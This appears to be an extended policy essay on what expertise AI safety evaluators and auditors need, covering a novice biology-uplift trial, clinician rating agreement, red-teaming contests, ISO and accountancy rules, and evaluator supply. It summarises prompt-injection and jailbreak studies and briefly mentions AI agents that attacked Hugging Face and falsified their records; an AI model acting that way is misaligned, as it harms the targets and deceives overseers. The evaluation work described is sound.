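All of this testing took place on paper or on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether AI helps beginners at a laboratory bench. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attempted five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safeguards turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. Earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with eight to ten people.

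Before the results came in, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated how many participants would complete the three core tasks. The researchers had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Completed the core tasks | Researchers' assumption | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 18.8% | 12.0% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
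| Internet and AI | 40.4% | 27.0% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. They also overestimated how many people would succeed without it. The researchers had consulted experts and run a pilot, yet novices found the laboratory procedures considerably harder than the researchers expected. One task, growing cells, was much easier than expected, even though it depends on hands-on skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

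The people consulted in this trial misjudged which steps beginners would find hard, although knowing this is supposed to be one of a virologist's main advantages. Someone who has grown cells for twenty years may have forgotten what it was like to start. But the published forecast combines experts with superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether the experts did better or worse than people with no background in biology.

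The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of AI to beginners, because only nine people finished the core tasks. By pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial today might well have a different result.

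One reason for the gap between results on screen and results in the lab may be that novices can't correct a model's mistakes. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. A virologist would spot the error and follow up without thinking about it, so if she tests the chatbot by talking to it as she normally would, she may overestimate how much it would help the beginner in the scenario.

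Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body for the largest AI developers, asks external assessors to examine this sort of question, such as whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. The report recommends that assessors combine technical proficiency in AI with expertise in the risk, such as a biologist's for biological risks. This recommendation rests on the members' considered opinion, not on an experiment. The Forum also helped fund the laboratory trial, which gives its members good reason to distrust a high score on a written test.

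### When clinicians grade the same answer

Experts can find more problems than other testers only if they broadly agree on what counts as a problem. Researchers have tested this agreement most thoroughly in mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from the company's models to people in serious distress. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable or undesirable 71 to 77% of the time.

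How impressive this agreement is depends on how often the clinicians approved answers. If each had approved half the answers at random, any two would have agreed 50% of the time, and 77% would be a large improvement. But if each had approved 80% at random, any two would have agreed 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly better. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't give the share of answers approved.

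Imperfect agreement matters less when clinicians compare two models. The clinicians found that the new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. A strict clinician and a lenient one can both notice an improvement of that size, since each judges both models by their own standard. They could still disagree about whether the new model is safe enough to release. Auditors usually have to make that kind of judgement, because they must say whether a system meets a criterion.

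The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed even though they had practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. They agreed least on whether a chatbot had been clear enough about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 on this point, including 163 of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers point out that an average may describe a standard none of the three holds.

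The strict psychiatrist reported giving high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. They disagreed partly about policy. More clinical training wouldn't resolve that, but a regulator could by deciding whether chatbots must give the reminder.

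The rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* does specify how to rate a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI. The chatbot gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", whatever the rater thinks. The figure of 0.77 given earlier suggests that clinicians using this rubric agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did. The rubric may not be the only reason, since the six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which also employed most of the researchers. They had also trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations.

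The same study has some rare evidence in favour of credentials. One psychologist with a doctorate and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. In 113 cases, one of the three disagreed with the other two. The psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of these, compared with about 38 if all three had dissented equally often. The psychologists were much more likely than their colleagues to be in the majority, but a majority can be wrong, and the study had only two psychologists.

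Together, these studies support requiring clinical expertise, but they give little reason to trust a single clinician's verdict, whatever the clinician's credentials. A rule that requires a credential would be much more useful if it also required the evaluator to use several raters and a written standard, and to publish how often the raters agreed.

### What testers can do without a subject

Researchers have studied testers who aren't subject experts since at least 2022, when Anthropic examined crowdworkers as red-teamers. In 2024, the STAR study used raters whose demographics matched the groups a harm would affect. Researchers have since recruited people with direct experience of the harm, and contest organisers have attracted far larger crowds.

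*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) is an example of the first approach. Twenty people, qualified by their own experience as targets of stereotyping, each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a model produce harmful content. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. The study had no comparison group of outsiders. Participants found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, a strain to consider before asking them to do it regularly.

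Public contests come closer to measuring skill at testing models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest, held from March to April 2025, in which red-teamers from around the world tried to make anonymised AI agents misbehave in realistic simulated jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute sponsored the contest along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants could see immediately whether an attempt had worked, so they could learn as they went.

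A later contest tested whether outsiders could make AI agents act against their users without the users noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. At least one attack succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

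At these rates, a subject expert working briefly could easily miss a weakness. If she made 20 attempts, each with the average contestant's chance of success, she would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once against the weakest model and about a 10% chance against the strongest. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled tester learns from failures, but persistence clearly matters a lot against a well-defended model.

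The contests can't show that subject knowledge is unnecessary, because the organisers decided beforehand what counted as a success. Contestants had to make an agent take a forbidden action, but they didn't have to recognise a new kind of harm or say how serious it was. The totals also don't separate professionals from hobbyists.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. One is that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better, so a good tester need not be a machine-learning researcher. Another is to start with the damage a product could do where people will use it, then work backwards to possible attacks. The same model could help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and the second use is much riskier. A tester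 has to know something about hospitals to work backwards from the harm it could do there.

The red team also warns that standard safety tests measure only harms that somebody has already defined. When newer models seemed unusually persuasive, its members had to work out for themselves how a criminal might use that ability, and they built a demonstration of an automated scam. Two more of the eight lessons are that automation can help cover more risks and that the human element is crucial. These are experienced practitioners' conclusions about their own work, and no different kind of team tested the same products for comparison.

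Getting past a model's refusals may be a more common skill than it sounds. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They lacked the skill to get the best results from the models after that. Safeguards on the newest models are probably harder to get past than those of 2025.

### Which kinds of expertise machines replace

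Software can already do some of the persistent work that contests reward. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people practise breaking AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The rate for those who used only automation was 76.9%.

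However, the users chose their own methods, and people who can write a program to attack an AI system are probably better at attacking AI systems. Persistence also distorts the comparison, because the researchers counted any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, whereas the typical user sent 18 requests in total and many presumably gave up. On some challenges that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster. Dreadnode, which runs the site, also carried out the study.

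*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared automated testing guided by human experts with random search. The guided testing succeeded more often, but the gains were generally largest where random search had already found weak safeguards, so the guidance exploited known weaknesses more fully and didn't uncover new ones. These experts knew about attacking models, and the comparison doesn't show whether guidance from a subject expert, such as a virologist, would have led the search somewhere new.

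Grading is also being automated, with mixed results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that many took their definition of harm from an earlier dataset or automated grader. When they ran several of these graders on the same answers, the verdicts sometimes differed, which could change the conclusion of a comparison between models. Some graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others count only answers that could plausibly do damage.

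Counting every answer that isn't a refusal is understandably appealing because it requires no subject knowledge. Judging whether those answers would actually help anyone do harm is harder, and an evaluator who reports only a success rate may have avoided doing so without readers realising.

Automated graders do best when experts have already defined what to look for. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a model was given the clinicians' form and instructions, and its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. Several different models gave similar results. Once clinicians have described in detail what a dangerous answer looks like, a model can apparently apply their rules to thousands of conversations. The clinicians gave the simulated patients mixed ratings for realism.

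AI graders are less reliable without such detailed rules. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared AI graders with people who had rated 1,000 conversations, and found that the AI scores broadly followed the human ones but were too generous. In a safety evaluation, scoring too generously is a much more serious problem than scoring too strictly.

Models and clinicians can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined whether medical answers left out information that patients need to stay safe. The AI grader wrongly marked answers as incomplete most often because it flagged gaps that didn't matter (50 to 81% of cases). When it wrongly passed an incomplete answer, it had most often missed the gap (49 to 77%). A doctor checking only the final verdicts would overlook these errors whenever the doctor and the grader agreed.

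Telling a model to act as an expert does little to bring its judgments closer to those of real experts. When Szymanski and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge as a dietitian or a psychologist, its overall agreement with real dietitians and psychologists rose by only four percentage points. On the clarity of mental-health answers, agreement fell from 70% to 40%. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and may do better, but an evaluator would need real experts to find out.

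Machines are therefore mostly replacing repetitive work: trying thousands of variations, answering questions with known answers, and applying a detailed rubric. Junior testers or hired graders used to do much of this. Machines have not replaced the people who decide what the rubric should contain, notice that an answer has left out the one warning that mattered, or can tell when the automated grader has gone wrong. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed that last skill when they had AI agents read their transcripts.

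In biology, the shortage is increasingly of people who can write questions that the best models can't already answer, and of people who can run a trial like the one in the summer of 2025. Such a trial needs a laboratory, months of preparation and experts willing to have their forecasts checked against the beginners' results.

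## Can mixed teams and professional certificates supply the expertise?

A rule can require that each person on an audit have the necessary expertise, or only that the team as a whole have it. It can also rely on a certificate showing that the auditor has a common core of knowledge, and leave the auditor to obtain the rest.

Few rule-makers expect one person to have all the expertise needed. The guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology list so many fields that hardly anybody will have trained in all of them. Engineers reached a similar view long before there were chatbots to test. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) is British guidance for people who judge, independently of the designers, whether a system is safe for its planned use. It advises that one person is unlikely to be competent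 enough to assess a complex system alone.

The virologist, the model tester and the systems auditor from the pathogen example could therefore do together what none of them could do alone. They would still have to decide how much each must know about the others' work and who is responsible for the result.

### What every member must know

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, goes into the most detail on this. It covers the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures companies use to manage their AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the standard's clauses. Every auditor on a team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles and how to measure whether a company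 manages its AI well. The one exception to the requirements for every auditor is knowledge of the technical aspects of the activity under audit, which the team may divide among its members. Some further subjects, such as data quality, bias and data science methods, are required only of the team as a whole.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, by contrast, a team should combine technical and domain knowledge, but there is no minimum for each member. The safety assessors' code falls between the two, since the team must be competent collectively and one assessor, typically a chartered engineer, takes responsibility for the whole assessment. The assessors also justify their competence in writing, for instance in the work plan, and bring in specialists whenever they find a gap in it.

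The written justification would be easy to copy. If a plan had to name the person who could recognise a workable viral protocol, the lack of a biologist would be obvious before testing began. As it stands, California's AB 1405 does not require even the finished report to mention gaps in the team's knowledge.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with each other and with their surroundings. More than half specified no auditor role. About two-thirds (65.5%) described several roles sharing the work, with an average of three per document. Domain experts took part in 44.8% of the audits and the system's developers in 46.6%.

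One audit in the review shows the appeal of mixed teams. A radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. The radiologist knows which mistakes would hurt a patient, and the data scientist may see that several of them have the same cause. But if the radiologist considers an error trivial and the data scientist thinks it will recur in worse forms, somebody has to decide what the report will say. Davis and colleagues found that the documents usually left implicit who that was.

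These figures describe the literature better than commercial practice, where an audit contract presumably names someone. The researchers searched the databases in November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

### How accountants borrow an expert

Financial auditors regularly hire outside experts for work they lack the knowledge to do, such as valuing works of art, estimating oil reserves or assessing a company's cybersecurity. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) has written new rules on using these experts. Its *Technical Overview* (2025) summarises the rules, and *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), from Hong Kong's accountancy institute (HKICPA), contains the full text. The rules take effect on 15 December 2026. For audits, they apply only to periods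 that begin on or after that date, so most yearly audits will first have to follow them for 2027.

Suppose an accounting firm agrees to audit a developer's safeguards against biological misuse and hires the virologist. The firm has to evaluate three things about her:

- **competence**, the nature and level of her expertise, including her training, her record of similar work and whether she can explain her methods and assumptions;
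- **capabilities**, whether she can use that competence in the circumstances, which depends on her time and resources;
- **objectivity**, whether bias, a conflict of interest or somebody's influence might affect her judgement.

Rules on AI evaluators tend to treat competence and capabilities as one requirement. SecureBio's biologists may have been as competent as anyone, but they might have failed the test of capabilities because they had only four business days to examine an OpenAI model.

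For an audit, the virologist must also disclose in writing any financial interest in the developer, any conflict of interest and any past work for the developer. If the developer counts as a public interest entity, the virologist must also disclose loans, gifts and public statements in the developer's favour.

The accounting firm may not use an expert's work if she lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, if it cannot reduce a threat to her objectivity to an acceptable level, or if it cannot determine whether she meets these conditions. The last rule could well exclude some specialists in biological or nuclear weapons, because secrecy law may prevent them from describing their past work with the company. The EU Code places no such explicit ban on AI developers choosing evaluators.

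The ethics code is less strict about emerging fields, acknowledging that they may have no professional body, no standards and few recognised experts. In these fields, the accountant can instead consider experience in a similar or established field, if it gives a reasonable basis for the work. Someone who tests AI agents might therefore qualify through an earlier career in software security. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to rely too heavily on such experience, because a security background alone would have done little to explain why the agents falsified their records.

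The code also has two large gaps for this purpose. First, it doesn't cover the accountant's own staff, or subcontractors who work under the accountant's direction, supervision and review. That makes sense if the accountant can catch their mistakes, but an accountant who can't read a viral protocol could miss most of a virologist's mistakes even while supervising her every day.

Second, these rules apply to the expert, while other standards cover whether her finished work is good enough. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, has amended several of those standards to fit the new code, including ISA 620, on auditors' experts, and ISAE 3000, on assurance other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. ISAE 3000 is more likely to apply to an AI audit. California's exception for accountants relies on the American institute's code and standards, so it wouldn't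 automatically adopt the new code or the IAASB's amendments.

### When the lead auditor can't judge the specialist's work

Suppose the systems auditor leads the audit and the virologist passes all three checks. The virologist asks the chatbot a hundred questions, once each, in the language she would use with a colleague. It refuses most and answers the rest vaguely. She reports that it gives no useful help with growing a virus. The systems auditor checks that the records are complete and puts the virologist's conclusion in the report. Both have done their jobs conscientiously, but the conclusion may still be wrong because neither is skilled at elicitation.

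The ethics code lists threats that can lead to this kind of failure. An accountant may lack the expertise to understand and explain the expert's findings, rely on the expert too much, or feel pressure to defer because of the expert's perceived authority. There can also be pressure to accept a finding because it has already taken a good deal of time and money.

The code suggests two safeguards, which are consulting someone else with the expertise to evaluate the work or having another expert repeat it. Another virologist might ask the same questions in the same way and get the same refusals, which would increase confidence in a bad result, but the model tester could probably find the fault in an afternoon.

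Repeating the work is also less useful if good experts disagree. When weighing these threats, the accountant is supposed to consider whether two parties doing the same work would be likely to get materially different results. Judging by the psychiatrists' disagreements over chatbots' answers, two parties would get different results in mental health. A lead auditor who hired a second psychiatrist might therefore end up with two verdicts and no way to choose between them.

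The safety assessors' code requires formal communications about safety to distinguish fact and evidence from opinion and judgement, which would help here. A reader who knows about elicitation would immediately see the problem from the factual statement "The model refused 80 of 100 questions, each asked once", whereas the judgement "The model gives no useful help" obscures it.

Brundage and colleagues also want a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the scope, assessments and conclusions. They recognise that the lead might be just a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest making leads sign their findings, as financial auditors do. Having to sign gives a lead a reason to ask harder questions, but to judge the answers she would still need some grounding in each subject or an adviser who wasn't involved in the testing.

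A lead is also supposed to notice risks that none of the specialists are checking. If a company hires penetration testers separately, they may look for ways to steal the model while the AI evaluators look at how it behaves, and both groups might not check whether somebody could poison its training data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead to see the penetration testers' findings even when a separate contract covers their work.

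### What an ISO certificate vouches for

A company can obtain a certificate showing that its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. The body that issues it can be accredited under rules that include ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) presents as a way to make such audits consistent and credible. Individual auditors need their own qualifications. The table applies the main requirements for these qualifications to the three candidates, assuming that the systems auditor has worked in computing for years and that the model tester came from software engineering.

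| Requirement for each auditor | Systems auditor | Model tester | Virologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education or equivalent training | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI | Meets it if she has the year with AI | Meets it | Fails |
| At least 24 hours' training that includes auditing AI management systems | Can take a course | Can take a course | Can take a course |
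| Ten audit days, or three management-system audits, within the last five years | Meets it | Fails | Fails |

The model tester could fill his gap by working as a trainee on a few audits, but the virologist would need a second career to fill hers. She could still join as an external technical expert, because the standard allows a certification body to contract with individuals. The body may not outsource the audit, so it could hire a biologist from SecureBio but could not hand the biology work to SecureBio. Brundage and colleagues prefer a looser arrangement in which organisations can act as subcontractors or form a consortium.

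Team leaders need more experience, including work supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have done that many when the standard came out, so three audits of information security management can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. During this period, a person may therefore lead an AI audit with experience largely in information security.

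These are sensible qualifications for finding out whether a company manages its AI properly. An auditor can establish that the company has a procedure for assessing biological risk, that somebody competent carried it out before each release, and that managers acted on the result. But a company could do all this with test questions that any virologist would consider too easy. The auditor would see a completed test and have no particular reason to doubt it.

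The standard requires a team to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people to the part of the management system responsible. That ability is valuable after an incident, but testing a model for a hazard means looking for a danger that nobody has reported yet. Training in management-system audits for 24 hours doesn't teach a team how to get past a model's refusals.

The standard does require knowledge specific to the client. Each auditor has to know the risks of the client's business sector, and the certification body has to define what the team needs to know about the technology and its use, such as language processing in health care. This works fairly well for a company whose chatbot only advises diabetics. For the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, though, the sector is AI and the uses include nearly everything, so the requirement is unlikely to put a virologist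 on the team.

The person who reviews the audit report must meet the same criteria as the auditors. A reviewer with the same background as the auditors should catch careless auditing but will tend to miss the same biological mistakes. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A hospital that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a developer's website can therefore learn something about the company, but very little about whether its chatbot is safe.

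### Britain's plan for a profession

Some practitioners want AI auditing to become a profession like accountancy. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors exists to organise one, but membership of a professional association isn't in itself evidence that somebody can test for a particular hazard. Auditing is one part of AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) reported that certifications in AI assurance existed but that their quality was hard to establish. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

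The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals. It objected to certifying processes because best practice is still emerging, so a certificate might imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slow to update their methods. Accrediting firms would be difficult because they offer varied services and few standards are ready.

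Both objections also apply to individuals, since an examiner needs to know what good practice is before testing anyone on it. The government accepted much of this. It warned that setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature, and planned to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first.

Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave the government some idea of the skills auditors might need. Every audit role needs knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, of regulation and ethics, and of particular sectors. People who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. There was no clear route into the job, and firms mostly trained auditors themselves.

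The roadmap's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common professional standard and a set of specialisms within it. This could suit AI auditing well if the specialisms include hazards. Model testers would choose a specialism in "technical assessment", but a client could not tell from it whether a tester understood viruses.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do the groundwork, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding organisations as UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts are also members. The organisations have a great deal of expertise in standards, measurement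 and computing, but none specialises in medicine or biosecurity. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors isn't a founding member.

The consortium has an initial term of one year. techUK's *One year on*, written a year after the roadmap, describes work in progress on the voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information auditors need from developers. A professional certificate would come only after all three are finished, so British clients can't yet ask for one.

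### A common core with endorsements for particular hazards

The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 is meant to combine the advantages of a general certificate and specialist knowledge. Everyone accredited would pass a foundation tier, and the paper suggests further endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Alignment concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and control concerns how to prevent harm if it doesn't.

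This would solve much of the problem with the lead auditor. If the virologist had passed the foundation tier, she would know that one refusal proves little. The systems auditor would know enough about models to ask how many times the virologist had tried. Neither would need to become an expert in the other's field, and a client could look for the biosecurity endorsement instead of interpreting a CV.

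Organisations could also obtain accreditation, based on their credentialed staff and quality management systems. As with California's IVOs, an organisation could keep its status after its only biologist has left. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke accreditation, which would help if it checked staff lists often enough.

Most of the proposed endorsements are still broad, and the one in biosecurity might cover plant disease as well as human viruses. Narrower endorsements would be more informative, but each would need its own examiners, and a scheme with sixty endorsements would be expensive to run and hard for clients to understand.

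### A hazard that has no endorsement

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk. Their six suggested endorsements match three of them reasonably well: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, and information security. None fits the fourth, "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. The list is only a suggestion, but any list of endorsements will leave some risks out.

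Suppose a company asks for an audit of whether its companion chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. The closest endorsement is probably capability evaluation. But an evaluator can't detect dependence in a short test of the model, because dependence develops in users over weeks or months. The team would need someone who can design a study of users, someone who can get reliable information from the company's usage records, and a clinician who can judge when heavy use has become harmful.

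The scheme would keep limited roles open to people without accreditation, so a psychologist could join the team immediately and work with colleagues who know how to run an audit. In this respect it is better than a rule that admitted only holders of the six endorsements, which would exclude her.

However, the person who knows most about the hazard would have the least authority on the team. The lead would have a foundation certificate and perhaps an endorsement in another field, but would have to judge a psychologist's work without training in psychology. Clients might also be misled, because an organisation with all six endorsements would appear to cover everything, and its report on dependence would carry the same accreditation as its report on cyberattacks.

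Three borrowed rules would reduce these problems considerably. The scheme could adopt the safety assessors' requirement to justify in writing why the team is competent to assess this particular system. The accountants' rule for emerging fields would let the psychologist qualify through experience in a similar field, such as gambling research. The accountants' ban would apply if the lead could not determine whether she was competent. The report should also state that no endorsement exists for the hazard, so readers don't mistake the general accreditation for a specialist one.

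The scheme would have worked better for the attack on Hugging Face. Its suggested endorsements already included alignment and control six months before the agents attacked, so a client could have asked for evaluators with that knowledge as well as security specialists. But someone would still have had to think of asking for them, because the test was officially about cybersecurity.

Before adding an endorsement for dependence, examiners would have to agree on what a competent evaluator of it knows, and the psychiatrists' disagreements suggest this could be slow. Even before the profession settles those disagreements, an endorsement could test whether candidates know how to measure and report them.

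### Should standards come before a register?

The California Chamber of Commerce has argued that the state should have standards for AI audits before it has a registry of auditors. Without standards, the state has nothing to measure auditors against, and registration may suggest competence that nobody has checked. A company might pay a registered auditor for an audit and later learn that a court or regulator considers the method worthless.

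A register can be useful without testing auditors. People who write standards could learn how auditors work in practice from the procedures that auditors disclose under AB 1405. If the state waited for complete standards before creating a register, auditors would keep selling their services with no public record of who they were.

The British government put the ethics code and skills framework ahead of any registration, but this doesn't really support the Chamber, because "registration" means something different in Britain than in California. California's register is only a list of people offering audits, whereas British professional registration assesses a person's skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, so it can't begin until the standards exist.

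The Chamber's argument is therefore much stronger against a licence than against a list. If California adopts the recommendation to license IVOs, officials will need a standard of expertise for each kind of hazard that a licence covers.

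## Are there enough qualified evaluators?

When a rule sets qualifications for evaluators, some people already doing the work have to stop. Those who remain have less competition and can charge more. Over several years, the higher pay may attract newcomers, who can now see that the job exists and train for it. But the shortage begins as soon as the rule takes effect, before these newcomers are trained. A rule introduced abruptly can therefore leave a field short of evaluators for years, even if it would eventually produce more of them.

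After asking companies, charities and academics how to hold AI developers to account, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warned that credentialing that is "too concentrated or stringent" could artificially constrain the supply of evaluators, which could raise costs, at least in the short term. The problem is worse when evaluators must also be strictly independent. Anthropic had told the agency that talent was concentrated inside private AI labs, so a rule that requires both experience with the most capable models and independence from the companies that build them excludes many of the people who have that experience.

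Lower standards might increase the supply of auditors but make audits less effective, so NTIA did not conclude that the bar should be low. A low bar can also drive out careful firms. Suppose a careful firm needs 80 person-days to test a chatbot and a careless one needs 10. If regulators and customers give both reports the same weight, the developer has little reason to pay for the longer test, and the careful firm must cut its work or find another business. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, expect similar pressure on the bodies that train and certify auditors, which can win customers with cheaper and faster courses. They want governments to set a minimum level of training and credentials. They also accept that auditors are already scarce, and that competition for them makes audits slower and more expensive.

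These arguments are compatible, since they address qualification requirements that are too strict and too lax, respectively. Whether a particular requirement is too strict or too lax depends on how many evaluators the rules call for and how many exist.

### An estimate of the people needed

The EU's Code of Practice allows a rough estimate of how many evaluators are needed. Its chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, so this estimate uses 10. If each company releases one new model a year, an outside team of four tests it for each of the Code's four specified risks, and each test lasts 20 business days, the period described in the Code as appropriate for most evaluations, the work comes to 10 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 3,200 person-days a year. At 220 working days per person, that would require about 15 full-time people.

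The team size and the number of models are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Assumptions (four risks in every case) | Person-days a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models, teams of four, 20 days | 3,200 | 15 |
| 30 models (three per company), teams of four, 20 days | 9,600 | 44 |
| 10 models, teams of four, 11 weeks | 8,800 | 40 |
| 10 models, teams of six, four months | 17,600 | 80 |
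| 300 models, teams of four, 20 days | 96,000 | 436 |

The longer periods come from real engagements. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining one claim, that Anthropic's models had not yet sped up its research beyond a set limit. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. The last row reflects a concern raised by the Code's chairs. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to adjust the definition so that it covers only the most advanced models.

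Fifteen people is an average over the year, and the number needed at one time can be much higher. Testing a single model for all four risks at once takes 16 people. If the teams work one after another, testing takes 80 business days, and few developers would willingly hold a finished model for four months. If three companies planned to release models in the same month, they would need 48 evaluators, some of whom would have no work the next month.

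Specialists in one risk also can't fill in for specialists in another. With ten models a year, each risk provides work for fewer than four full-time specialists. That is little business for a firm that tests only for, say, harmful manipulation, and if two of its four specialists left, cyber specialists couldn't replace them.

### Knowledge in the team or in each person

The estimate counts people without distinguishing them by what they know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 108 people are available to test models for biological misuse. Of these, 40 know only the hazard, 60 know only how to test models, and 8 know both. A rule can require the team as a whole to have both kinds of knowledge, as the Code does, or require both from every member. It could also require both from just one member, who can then judge the others' work.

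| Who must know both the hazard and model testing | Teams of four | 20-day tests a year | 11-week tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, if the team covers both | 27 | 297 | 108 |
| One member of each team | 8 | 88 | 32 |
| Every member | 2 | 22 | 8 |

Ten companies need 10 biological tests a year if they have one model each, and 30 if they have three each. The strictest rule excludes 100 of the 108 people. It leaves enough capacity for 10 short tests, but not for 30, or for 10 tests of the length METR needed at Anthropic. The middle rule leaves barely enough capacity for 30 long tests. It would also largely solve the problem of a lead auditor who can't judge a specialist's work, provided the lead is the person with both kinds of expertise.

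In a real pool of evaluators, the mix of expertise would vary by hazard. Most people who know about loss of control also test models, so requiring every evaluator to have both kinds of expertise would exclude few of them. The requirement would exclude the most people for nuclear and biological weapons, where the two careers have hardly overlapped until recently.

### Who does the work in late 2026

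METR, the nonprofit that appears most often in this field, had around 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, complained that it was struggling to hire researchers. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she said the obstacle was talent, not money. Job postings offered up to $503,000 a year. METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to pay 35 people that top salary for about four years if it spent the money on nothing else.

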